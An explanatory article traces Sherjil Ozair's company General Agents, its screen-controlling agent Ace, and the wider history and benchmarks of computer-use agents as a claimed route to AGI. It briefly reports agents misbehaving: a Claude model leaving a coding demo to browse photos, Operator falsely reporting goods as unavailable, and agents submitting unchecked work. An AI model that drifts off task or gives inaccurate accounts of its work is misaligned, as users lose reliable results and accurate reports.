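# Sherjil Ozair's case for general computer-use agents as a route to AGI

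## Before 2025: computer-use agents and Ozair's background

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by reading a screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent opens windows, clicks buttons and fills in fields until it finishes the task or gets stuck. Sherjil Ozair, a machine-learning researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, co-founded General Agents to build such agents. The company released one, Ace, as a research preview in April 2025.

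Computer-use agents are attractive because almost every office program has a screen interface for people to use. An agent that could operate any such interface could do a great deal of human work without anyone first rebuilding the software. The approach is also relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. An agent's competence with unfamiliar software would be some evidence of general ability, though how much is debatable.

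### How the agent works

Suppose a bookkeeper needs to copy an invoice from a 1990s accounting program into a customer's web form. The bookkeeper leaves both windows open and types "copy invoice 1047 into the payment form".

The agent's software takes a screenshot and passes it, with the instruction, to a model. The model outputs one action, such as a double click 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top, where the row for invoice 1047 is. The software performs the click and the invoice opens. The software then takes another screenshot, and the model outputs the next action. Some rounds later, the agent has brought the browser to the front, clicked in the box marked "Amount" and typed 1,250.00. The next screenshot shows whether the figure is in the right box. The loop runs until the model signals that the task is complete or impossible, or until the agent reaches a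 step limit.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for computer-use agents, formally describes an agent's interaction with a computer as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*(*t*), consisting of the instruction and a view of the screen, and takes an action *a*(*t*). The action moves the computer from state *s*(*t*) to *s*(*t*+1), and the agent receives a new observation. The process is "partially observable" because the screen shows only some of the computer's state. For example, it may not show whether an accounting program has saved a change, or that a web form behind another window has an error message on it. The agent can only move the pointer, click, drag, scroll, type text, press or hold keys, and signal that it is waiting, giving up or done.

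Much of the difficulty is clicking in the right place. Anthropic said that training its Claude models to count pixels accurately was critical, because the model has to work out how far to move the cursor horizontally and vertically. Timing is also a problem. The agent receives nothing between screenshots, so it can miss a short-lived notification, as TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* pointed out. If a payment form shows "session expired" for two seconds, the agent may keep typing into an expired page.

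### The same invoice through an API

An application programming interface, or API, is a defined set of commands through which one program calls another without using its screen. An agent working through APIs would request invoice 1047 from the accounting program without opening the invoice window, receive a record with labelled fields for the date, the net amount and the tax, and send those values to the customer's system in a second call. The job might take a second or two, and the agent could not click on the wrong box because it would not be clicking at all.

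But the API-based agent needs considerable preparation. Each program must have an API that includes the command in question. Someone has to grant the agent access, and someone (or the model) has to know which fields in the two systems correspond. A 1990s accounting program may well have no API, and then the agent cannot start. The screen-based agent can start wherever a person could, provided it has a computer it may control, an account with the right permissions, and a model able to make sense of the windows. *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explains that in Anthropic's 2024 version, the developer supplies the computer and sends the model text and screenshots of the computer's current state.

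The two agents also fail in different ways. When an API call fails, it often returns an error message, for instance because a key has expired or a supplier has renamed a field. It can also fail silently, for instance if the net amount goes where the gross amount belongs. The screen-based agent has many more chances to fail silently. It may read a 3 as an 8 in a small font, enter 4 March as 3 April, or press "Submit" twice because the page was slow. Xie and colleagues found that the models of early 2024 clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions and got lost when an unexpected window appeared.

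An agent can also use a structured description of what is on screen, an option between working from pixels and calling APIs. Browsers keep such a description of each page, called the Document Object Model (DOM). Operating systems keep a similar one for open windows, called the accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind users rely on. An agent with access to either receives an entry such as "button, Submit" with its position, so it does not have to find the button in an image. But old or unusual software may expose a poor description or none. For that reason, Xie and colleagues argued that agents should eventually work from screenshots alone, even though their models did worst that way.

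### From World of Bits to Operator

Researchers were building computer-use agents before chatbots made them practical. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), an OpenAI project, introduced a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, and the researchers saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on unchanging copies. The researchers trained agents partly through behaviour cloning, in which a model learns from recordings of people at work to predict the action a person took in the same situation. They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and is rewarded for success. The agents could complete a range of tasks but performed far worse than people.

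Five years later, a DeepMind team tried the same combination with much more data. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) noted that the 2017 researchers had collected only 17 hours of human recordings, and that agents trained to imitate them solved just 5% more tasks than one acting at random. The DeepMind team paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours, on MiniWoB++, a set of 104 small web exercises that range from pressing a button to booking a flight. Their agent learned from the recordings and from rewards at the same time, and it matched the average human score. Much of the improvement came from the extra data. With a thousandth of the recordings, about six hours, the agent did not do significantly better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its performance kept rising up to the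 full set.

Two other findings in that paper bear on generality, and they pull in different directions. A single agent that trained on all 104 exercises did much better than separate agents with the same amount of practice per exercise, so some of what it learned on one task carried over to others. On the other hand, the agent depended heavily on the DOM. When Humphreys and colleagues removed that input and left only pixels, performance fell by 75%. An agent with that weakness would be of little use in front of the old accounting program. The exercises were also tidy in ways that office work is not: the instructions came from templates, a script settled whether the agent had succeeded, and the environment even handed the agent the strings it had to type. (Without those strings the agent learned a workaround, highlighting text in the instruction and dragging it into the box.)

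OSWorld, in 2024, set a harder test, with 369 tasks on real desktop software, including a browser, an email program, an image editor and the LibreOffice office suite. Each task begins in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset, often with files already open, as they would be midway through a working day. When the agent stops, a script checks the result, regardless of how the agent got there. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether they are gone. Of the tasks, 101 involve more than one application, as the invoice job does, and 30 are impossible. The agent earns credit on the impossible tasks only by recognising that they can't be done.

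Xie and colleagues measured human performance at 72.36%. Their testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not used these particular programs before, so the figure reflects what capable newcomers can do, and experts could score higher. The best model, GPT-4, scored 12.24% by reading the accessibility tree as text, without screenshots. No model passed 6% from screenshots alone. On tasks that spanned several applications, no model reached 8% with any kind of input, while people scored 73%.

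Commercial releases followed quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a public beta of computer use for developers on 22 October 2024. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld from screenshots, nearly double the next best system's score according to TechRepublic. TechRepublic also reported Anthropic's admission that the model had left its task during one coding demonstration to browse photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

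OpenAI released its own agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025, at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model behind it, which combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Before each action, the model writes out its reasoning about the current and earlier screenshots. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld, compared with 22.0% for the previous best and 72.4% for people. It improved less on browser-only tests, scoring 58.1% on WebArena and 87.0% on WebVoyager, where specialised browsing agents had already scored 57.1% and 87.0%. Unlike those agents, it used only the screen, mouse and keyboard, with the same set of actions that it used on a full desktop.

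OpenAI presented this "universal interface" as a way to reach the "long tail" of software that has no API made for agents. In OpenAI's own trials, Operator created a shopping list in the to-do program Todoist ten times out of ten, but it succeeded only four times out of ten at formatting text in an unfamiliar web editor. OpenAI explained that the model struggled with interfaces it had rarely seen in training. Operator found a suitable concert hall in London in eight attempts out of ten when the prompt included hints on using the website, and in three out of ten without them. A screen-based agent would be most useful for software like the 1990s accounting program, but in early 2025 it was also most likely to fail there. OpenAI had trained the model to ask the user before taking actions with outside consequences, such as placing an order or sending an email, so a person would check the invoice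 form before it went out.

The agents' starting point was the main change since 2017. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that OpenAI staff who worked on a later product, ChatGPT agent, traced its computer-use component back to the 2017 paper and gave it the codename "World of Bits 2". The early agents began from almost nothing, whereas the newer ones began as large models trained broadly on text and images, which could already complete basic tasks before any reinforcement learning. One team member guessed that the computing power for training had grown roughly 100,000-fold. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) found the same shift in a review of 87 agents from the research literature of 2018 to 2024. It also found that researchers were moving from text descriptions of the screen to images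 and using behaviour cloning more, but that agents were still weak at planning over many steps and generalising to new software.

### Ozair's path to General Agents

Ozair came to computer-use agents from research on generative models, which learn to produce data resembling the examples they train on. In 2014, while visiting the Université de Montréal from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, he was one of eight co-authors of *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014). The paper introduced generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. In theory, training ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator's best estimate is always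 one half.

This has only a loose connection to office software, but some of Ozair's later work comes closer. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2019 paper he wrote with Ankesh Anand, Evan Racah and others on learning the state of Atari games without supervision. According to the abstract on his alumni page at Mila, the Montréal AI institute, the aim was to train a network to recover a game's underlying variables from what it observes, without rewards. A computer-use agent faces a similar problem when it has to infer from a picture which window is active and which field is still empty. Ozair then moved to planning, which means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their effects. He was first author of *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), written with Ioannis Antonoglou, Oriol Vinyals and three others, which *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness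 Guarantees* (2023) cites. He did not co-author DeepMind's 2022 paper on computer control.

Ozair's interest in agents as a business predates General Agents. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Antonoglou had left DeepMind to start an AI agent company with two former colleagues, Ozair and Misha Laskin. The evidence for Ozair's work at Tesla is weaker. Happenstance's *Sherjil Ozair*, an automatically compiled profile, lists a brief research role there after DeepMind, focused on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. If that is right, he had also worked on a system that, like a computer-use agent, turns images into control actions.

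Ozair founded General Agents in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos’ AI Startup Acquires Computer Agent Maker General Agents*, and became its chief executive. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025) names William Guss, a former OpenAI researcher, as the other founder.

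## April 2025: the case for working through the screen, and Ace

General Agents released Ace in the first days of April 2025, along with demonstration videos and a clicking test that other developers could run on their own models. Ozair announced the release on X. He is not known to have argued in any post, interview or forum comment that computer-use agents lead to AGI, or to have said when he expected AGI to arrive. Readers can only piece together such an argument from what he and his company said about narrower topics.

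### What Ozair and the company said

General Agents' stated mission was to "liberate humanity from digital labor". The phrase appears in two of its job advertisements, *Software Engineer* (2025) and *Product Engineer* (2025), which a recruitment site dated October and December 2025. The mission was already public at launch, since Kai's *General Agents* (2025) paraphrased it on 4 April. *Software Engineer* also invited recruits to help scale the company's agents "to the next order-of-magnitude of intelligence", but neither advertisement mentions AGI. An agent could relieve people of much digital labor, such as copying invoices, without having anything like the full range of human abilities.

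On its launch page the company also made a prediction: "As we increase training resources, Ace will become more intelligent and capable."

Ozair offered to answer questions in *Ace*, a thread that huerne started on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He answered one, about software that Ace had never seen. His reply is the closest he came in public to explaining why Ace's training should work for programs in general.

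### From one interface to any computer task

These statements suggest the following argument.

1. Most digital work passes through one interface: the screen, mouse and keyboard. (Reconstructed. General Agents said only that Ace "works like we do", clicking and typing in response to the screen and a prompt. OpenAI had come closer to stating the premise with its phrase "universal interface".)
2. Recordings of people at work can supply training data for any program. (Stated by Ozair in a weaker form. He was talking about business software and "lesser-known software and workflows", and "any" stretches his words.)
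3. Accuracy rises with training. (Stated by the company.)
4. So one agent can learn any computer task. (Reconstructed.)

The conclusion goes further than the premises, which show, at most, that for any given program somebody could make recordings and train an agent to use it. That might mean a separate agent for each program, and Ozair did speak of building "custom agents" for businesses. A single agent for everything also requires that practice on one program helps with the next. DeepMind's 2022 team had found some transfer of this kind, though only among small web exercises. Enough transfer could eventually let the agent use programs it had not been trained on, so that General Agents would not have to pay for recordings of every program and perhaps of every redesign.

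Getting from there to general intelligence requires another premise. Adept, an earlier start-up, supplied one when it announced ACT-1, a model that carried out typed requests in a web browser. *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an interview with Adept's David Luan, quotes the announcement, in which Adept described general intelligence as the ability to do "anything a human can do in front of a computer". By that definition, an agent that could learn and perform every computer task would already be AGI.

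Adept's definition is defensible. People use computers to write proofs, design bridges and draft contracts, so "anything" covers most intellectual work. But operating a wide range of software is not enough to meet it, since an agent could fill in forms in ten thousand different programs and be able to do nothing else. The definition also does not favour the screen over other routes, because in the same passage Adept envisages a model trained on every software tool, API and web app. Adept built ACT-1 to work from a custom rendering of the browser window and choose among the elements on the page, a narrower interface than Ace's.

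Someone who defines AGI by the full range of human cognitive abilities needs a different premise, that training a model to predict what people do at their computers will give it the abilities behind those actions. Language models are an encouraging precedent, since training on text gave them some capacity to reason about what the text describes. But screen recordings contain less of the reasoning than text does. If the bookkeeper studies an invoice for five minutes, decides it is fraudulent and closes the window, the recording shows a still picture for five minutes and then a click.

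Yu Su's essay *Computer Use* links computer use to AGI more cautiously, describing computer-use agents as perhaps "the biggest opportunity and challenge for AGI". Its subtitle refers to Moravec's paradox, that skills people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are often the hardest to build into machines. The comparison makes computer use look as much like an obstacle to AGI as a route to it.

### Training on recordings

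A commenter called chews, who worked with custom Java applications in finance, asked whether Ace could learn programs it had never seen. Ozair replied that Ace was "uniquely designed to support that". He wrote that the company's training staff "simply record their screens and mouse+keyboard events" and that the company turns the recordings into behaviour-cloning data.

He gave no formula, but behaviour cloning has a standard one. Let *x*(*t*) be the screen at step *t*, *a*(*t*) the action the person took next, and *g* the instruction. Training adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to maximise

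Σ log *p*θ( *a*(*t*) | *x*(1), …, *x*(*t*), *g* )

where the sum runs over every step of every recording. In words, the model should give as much probability as possible to what the person actually did, considering the instruction and everything on the screen so far.

In one step of the invoice job, the payment form is open and the bookkeeper in the recording clicks the box marked "Amount". If the half-trained model gives that click a probability of 0.5, a click on "Date" 0.3 and a click on "Reference" 0.2, the step contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, to the sum. Such a model typically computes a raw score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Calculus shows that training should raise the score for the recorded action in proportion to 1 − 0.5 and lower the scores for "Date" and "Reference" in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. If one update changed the scores by exactly those amounts,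 the probabilities would become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the step's contribution would improve to −0.38.

The update changes parameters that the model uses on every screen, so training on this form also changes how the model handles other forms. Any generality in the trained agent has to come from these shared parameters.

The calculation does not depend on the program being well known, which explains Ozair's confidence about the Java applications. A model trained on public text and images may never have seen a program that exists only inside one bank, and Operator had already struggled with unfamiliar software. Ozair's remedy was to record people using the program. The bank would not have to write an API, and its staff would not have to learn anything new. Video Highlight's *The Fastest "Computer Control" Agent I've Ever Seen*, a summary of Matthew Berman's YouTube video about Ace, also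 says that experts can record their normal work without special tools.

Ozair did not say how many hours of recordings a new program would need, and the offer to chews depends heavily on that number. DeepMind's 2022 agent had needed far more than a few hours for simple web exercises, but an agent that had already learned a hundred other programs might need less. A developer on another team, announcing *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* on Hacker News in February 2026, wrote that the team trained "on the internet" and had stored 11 million hours of computer video, about 1,700 times as much as DeepMind's recordings. Using internet video is a cheaper way to cover popular software, but that video is unlikely to include a bank's private Java program.

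### A million tasks and 557 clicks

General Agents said that its "software specialists and domain experts" had trained Ace on over a million tasks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether a typical task was switching on dark mode or editing a video. The company had two models, ace-control-small and ace-control-medium. It described its technology as "video-language-action models", which take in screen video and a written instruction and output actions. SiliconANGLE noted that researchers mainly use this design for robots.

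In the demonstrations, according to Video Highlight, Ace copied a picture of a dog from Chrome and sent it by iMessage, slowed down a clip in the video editor Premiere, looked for the cheapest flight from San Francisco to New York on 4 May, and moved contacts from an Excel file into HubSpot, a program for managing customers. The HubSpot task is close to the bookkeeper's. The demonstrations show that one agent could work in several unrelated programs, but not how often it failed.

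The company's quantitative evidence was a test of single clicks. General Agents' *showdown-clicks* (2025) describes a collection of 5,679 left clicks that people made while doing tasks on macOS in late 2024. The company released 557 of them. Each example has a screenshot, an instruction and a box around the correct area to click. The model receives the screenshot and instruction and outputs a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box.

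| Model | Correct clicks | Delay per click |
|---|---|---|
| ace-control-medium | 77.6% | 0.53 s |
| ace-control-small | 72.9% | 0.32 s |
| Operator | 64.3% | 6.39 s |
| Molmo-72B | 54.8% | 6.60 s |
| UI-TARS-72B | 54.4% | 1.98 s |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.7% | 9.66 s |
| OmniParser V2 with GPT-4o | 51.7% | 12.64 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.4% | 3.07 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.8% | 3.79 s |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 2.50 s |

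The larger Ace model placed 432 of the 557 clicks correctly, and Operator placed 358. With so few examples, the margins of error are about four percentage points either way, so its lead over Operator is probably real, but the gap between the two Ace models may not be. The difference in speed is much larger. In a job that takes twenty actions, Operator would spend about two minutes deciding what to do, and the larger Ace model would spend about eleven seconds.

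Part of that difference arose because Operator and Claude (run in its "thinking" mode) reasoned before clicking, whereas Ace produced its clicks in about half a second. Reasoning first adds needless delay when the right button is obvious, though it may be worth the wait when the choice is difficult. General Agents also warned that delays depend on demand, hardware and location. It served Ace through its own system but said it could not see most of these factors for other developers' models.

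Benjamin Anderson, who was working on computer-use models himself, cast doubt on the accuracy figures. He ran the test on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model, with 3 billion parameters, and got 50%, about twice what General Agents had reported for the 72-billion-parameter version. In *computer use evals are a mess*, he traced most of the discrepancy to the prompt. General Agents had adapted its prompt from Qwen's official examples, which offered actions including scrolling, dragging and typing. Anderson's prompt allowed only a click, in a format that seemed to suit the model. He thought General Agents had done nothing outrageous and had apparently trained a fast, capable agent, but concluded that such scores depend too much on the set-up to trust.

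Later results support this. H Company's *Holo models* includes Showdown among its tests, and a fuller table from H Company gives the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 41.0% and the 3-billion one 50.3%, very close to Anderson's figure. It also gives H Company's own Holo1.5-72B 76.8% and a rival, UI-Venus-72B, 75.6%, roughly level with the larger Ace model. So Ace's lead in clicking was short-lived, and General Agents had probably exaggerated its lead over Qwen without meaning to. Anderson also complained that developers leave better models out of their charts. *WebSight* (2025) does this. It reprints most of General Agents' figures but omits both Ace models and calls OpenAI's 64.27% the state of the art.

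Even a perfectly fair click test would measure little of what it takes to finish a task. Hugging Face's *ScreenSuite* classifies Showdown as a test of single-step actions and puts OSWorld in a separate category for multi-step tasks. In Showdown, a person has already brought the computer to the right screen, and the model only has to make the next left click. The bookkeeper's agent also has to decide which window to open, type the amount, notice a warning and know when to stop, and its errors can accumulate. Showdown's screens were also fairly small, at most 1680 by 1050 pixels. *ScreenSpot-Pro*, a harder clicking test described in *GUI-Libra* (2026), uses dense professional screens of up to 5120 by 2880.

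The scoring rule is also slightly too strict. Clicking the label beside a tick box often ticks the box, but a test may count that click as a miss. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined 11 models on a similar benchmark and found that 6.4% of the clicks marked wrong overall, and 14.4% of those on web pages, would have had the right effect. If the 6.4% rate applied to Showdown, the larger Ace model would gain about 1.4 points and Operator about 2.3, and their order would not change.

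The company supported the third premise, that accuracy rises with training, with a chart on the launch page that plotted accuracy against training resources at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times a starting amount. Four doublings are enough to suggest a trend, but "training resources" could mean more recordings, more computing power or a bigger model, and the cost of continuing would differ greatly between them. If the chart plotted click accuracy, the curve must also flatten as it nears 100%, and it can't show whether an agent will finish a job. DeepMind's 2022 results support the premise better because they are based on completed tasks.

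### The Hacker News objections

In huerne's thread, a commenter called joshstrange dismissed the promise of steady improvement as "hopium" and pointed out that retraining a model is slow and expensive. He or she also objected to trip-booking as a demonstration, because clicking on the first result is easy, while a person choosing somewhere to stay reads dozens of listings and weighs price against location, cleaning fees and amenities. Berman's video shows Ace moving quickly through an Airbnb booking in Cairo, which doesn't answer the objection. This kind of choice is especially hard to learn through behaviour cloning, because a recording shows which flat somebody chose but rarely why. If a traveller chose the ground floor because of a bad knee, the model can't learn that reason unless the knee is mentioned in the instruction or on the screen.

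The commenter also expected to have to "babysit" the agent, and compared it with shopping through an Amazon Echo, where there was little to gain and possibly a lot to lose. Ace's speed makes supervision harder, because nobody can approve two clicks a second. The agent would have to stop on its own before it paid or sent anything, as OpenAI had trained Operator to do. General Agents acknowledged on the launch page that Ace made mistakes, and showed some of them. A mistake with a supplier's payment would be much harder to forgive than one with a picture of a dog.

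Another commenter, gkolli, asked whether a model trained on recordings would find the most efficient way to do a task, given that people often don't. The training objective gives no reason to expect that it would. If seven bookkeepers in ten save a file through the menu and the others use the keyboard shortcut, a perfect imitator gives the menu a probability of 0.7, and if it always picks the most likely action, it will use the menu every time. Imitation removes bad habits only when people's habits differ. A few wasted clicks hardly matter at Ace's speed, but a habit of not checking the tax would matter. Reinforcement learning could correct this by rewarding results, and the company's advertisements listed it among the team's skills, but Ozair mentioned only cloning.

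Ozair did not reply in the thread to any of these points, to a request for more detail about the training data, or to timabdulla's question about how Ace performed on WebVoyager, WebArena and OSWorld. The benchmark question was the most useful one anyone asked, because an OSWorld score would have allowed a comparison with Operator on whole tasks. General Agents described Showdown as a suite of "offline and online benchmarks", but the results it released with the dataset covered only single clicks. There may have been an innocent reason for the missing score. The company demonstrated Ace on macOS, and OSWorld's tasks run mainly on Linux, so a poor result might have reflected an unfamiliar interface, though a general agent should be able to handle one.

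## From mid-2025: doubts about reliability and generality, and later results

In the year after Ace's release, critics doubted whether computer-use agents were reliable enough to get through a whole job without a mistake that spoiled it. They also questioned the agents' generality, doubting whether one that managed familiar jobs could pick up new ones as an employee does. They wrote about agents in general, mainly those from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that any of them had tested Ace or was replying to Ozair.

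### A sixteen-item shopping list

In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) described a week in June 2025 using agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese start-up Manus. OpenAI's Operator did best but still performed badly. Lee gave it a picture of a shopping list with 16 items ticked. It added five unticked items, read the "(5)" after bananas as 15 and left out the Cheerios. After Lee corrected the list, it found the right shop's website without trouble but put only 13 of the 16 items in the basket. On a second attempt, the site logged it out, and it began wrongly reporting that some goods were not available for delivery. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, whereas Lee did it by hand in under four minutes.

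Lee expected developers to fix these errors. The "dead end" in the title refers to a different objection, that even a competent agent would be a clumsy way to use websites people can already use themselves. That objection is hard to dispute for grocery shopping. Yu Su suggests in *Computer Use* that agents might instead be useful for tasks people never get round to, such as claiming a small refund or appealing an insurance decision. Even if an agent takes half an hour to file a refund claim, that is better than the claim never being filed, provided it is correct.

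### Fifty steps in a row

Andrej Karpathy helped build World of Bits at OpenAI and later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla. In an October interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said that people didn't yet use agents as they would an employee because the agents "just don't work". He listed computer use among the things they couldn't do, and guessed that fixing all the problems would take about ten years. He also drew on his time at Tesla to describe a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten in a demonstration may therefore still be far from a product.

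The nines matter because errors accumulate. Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any error ruins the job. The agent then completes the job with probability *p* to the power *n*. Over 50 steps, 95% success per step gives about an 8% chance of completing the job, 99% gives 61%, and 99.9% gives 95%. Su says many unattended uses need a success rate of around 95% or more, which for a 50-step job means 99.9% per step.

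An agent that notices its mistakes can manage with much less. Let *c* be the share of errors that it catches, undoes and tries again. The chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − *p* to

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)*c*)

where the denominator allows for the fact that a second try can fail too. Over 50 steps the chance of finishing becomes:

| Success per step | No errors caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
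|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

So an agent with 99% success per step that catches nine in ten of its errors does as well as one with 99.9% success that catches none. In the invoice job, the agent can fix a wrong figure in the "Amount" box with a few keystrokes if it checks before pressing "Submit". After that, noticing the error doesn't undo it, and putting it right may require a refund and an apology.

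The calculation also simplifies by treating errors as independent. A model that misreads one accounting program's font will misread it every time, so the agent may be dependable in most programs and useless in that one.

The method Ozair described is also weak at teaching a model to correct mistakes. Skilled staff make few mistakes while being recorded, so the recordings contain few examples of corrections for a model to imitate. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) describes how the start-up instead used reinforcement learning, with scripts that checked results and supplied the rewards, and trained its agent to check each step and repair a failure on the next turn.

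### OSWorld from late 2025

AGI, Inc. reported on 23 October 2025 that this agent had completed 76.26% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 38.1% for Operator nine months earlier and 72.36% for the human testers. But the company wrote that it had trained on "synthetic and OSWorld tasks", so the score partly reflects training on the test's tasks or very similar ones.

General-purpose models soon reached the same level. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI figures reported by DevStyler. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives mid-year scores of 78.4% for Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash, 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August, lists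 Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without using the accessibility tree or any code, and a specialised agent at 90.2%.

That left little room for improvement on the benchmark, which was never very demanding. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the tasks and concluded that a near-perfect score would show only that a model could carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux. Two papers from June 2026 tested longer tasks.

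*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four, and an agent had to get every task in a chain right. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 31% of the chains when given the tasks one at a time and 15% when given them all at once. In the first setting, it succeeded at 63% of the individual tasks. If those successes were independent, it would complete about a quarter of the chains, which is roughly in line with the 31% observed. In a sample of 320 failures, 60% were near misses, in which the agent produced the right kind of file but with a wrong value or format. For work such as bookkeeping, an agent that stopped with an error message would probably be preferable.

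*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 new tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is a longer, more complex version of the invoice job. The agent must follow a PDF guide to file an expense claim in an old web portal, match receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier claim, respond to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about a discrepancy. Opus 4.8 did best, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks at a cost of about $72 per task. It earned 54.8% of the available partial credit, which the benchmark awards for the parts of a task completed correctly. In a comparison by task length, none of the models compared finished any task that took people more than 163 minutes.

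The agents forgot constraints, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. These mistakes were now a bigger problem than clicking. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on detecting and repairing their own errors. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, averaged 318 actions per task and completed 13.9% of tasks. If errors were independent and never corrected, even a success rate of about 99.4% per action would produce this low completion rate.

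Developers improved on these results within months, although the published scores are awkward to compare.

| Model | Reported | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 2.0, all tasks | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 2.0, probably modified | 41.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 2.0, offline tasks | – | 65.7% |
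| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2.0, offline tasks | – | 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 79.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 81.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 2.1, offline tasks | – | 89.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the September figures for OpenAI's models from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the 41.7% from a tracking site, AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026). OpenAI notes that Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading when it tested Fable 5.1, which probably affects the 41.7%. GPT-6 Astra gained seven points between September and November though it was not a new model, so part of the apparent progress comes from the revised test or the way each company ran it. These differences don't account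 for all of the progress, because Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Fable 5.1 on the same version, in the same table.

However, partial-credit scores can be much higher than the share of jobs finished. In June, a score of 54.8% corresponded to 20.6% of jobs finished, so a score of 89.3% could still include many expense claims with one wrong number.

Speed also improved. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra spends about 40 minutes on a task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The human median of 1.6 hours is for the full set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agent had become faster than a person on long jobs. Lee found the opposite with the groceries.

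### Real office work, and Karpathy's reversal

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In an earlier attempt in February, models had failed every task. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. The newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including these two, met the standard for an employee.

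In Anthropic's results on the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and its predecessor 17.9%. As on the other test, the models are still far from fully reliable, but here they improved faster. Neither test isolates screen use, since the models could also write code and documents directly. This hardly matters to an employer, but it makes the scores harder to use as evidence about screen-based agents, because a model might fail at planning a research project for reasons unrelated to menus and buttons.

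Karpathy changed his mind in far less than ten years. Wiblin (2026), in an episode recorded in July, recounts that Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" of programming. Programs are text, and a programmer can run them to see whether they work, so coding agents could catch mistakes more easily than an agent looking at a payment form. Wiblin was not entirely persuaded by the evidence of acceleration, and considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the main unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

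Karpathy's ten-year estimate now looks far too long for short desktop tasks. But his argument about the nines of reliability still applies to long jobs that nobody checks, and the Epoch results are what one would expect from it.

### Learning on the job

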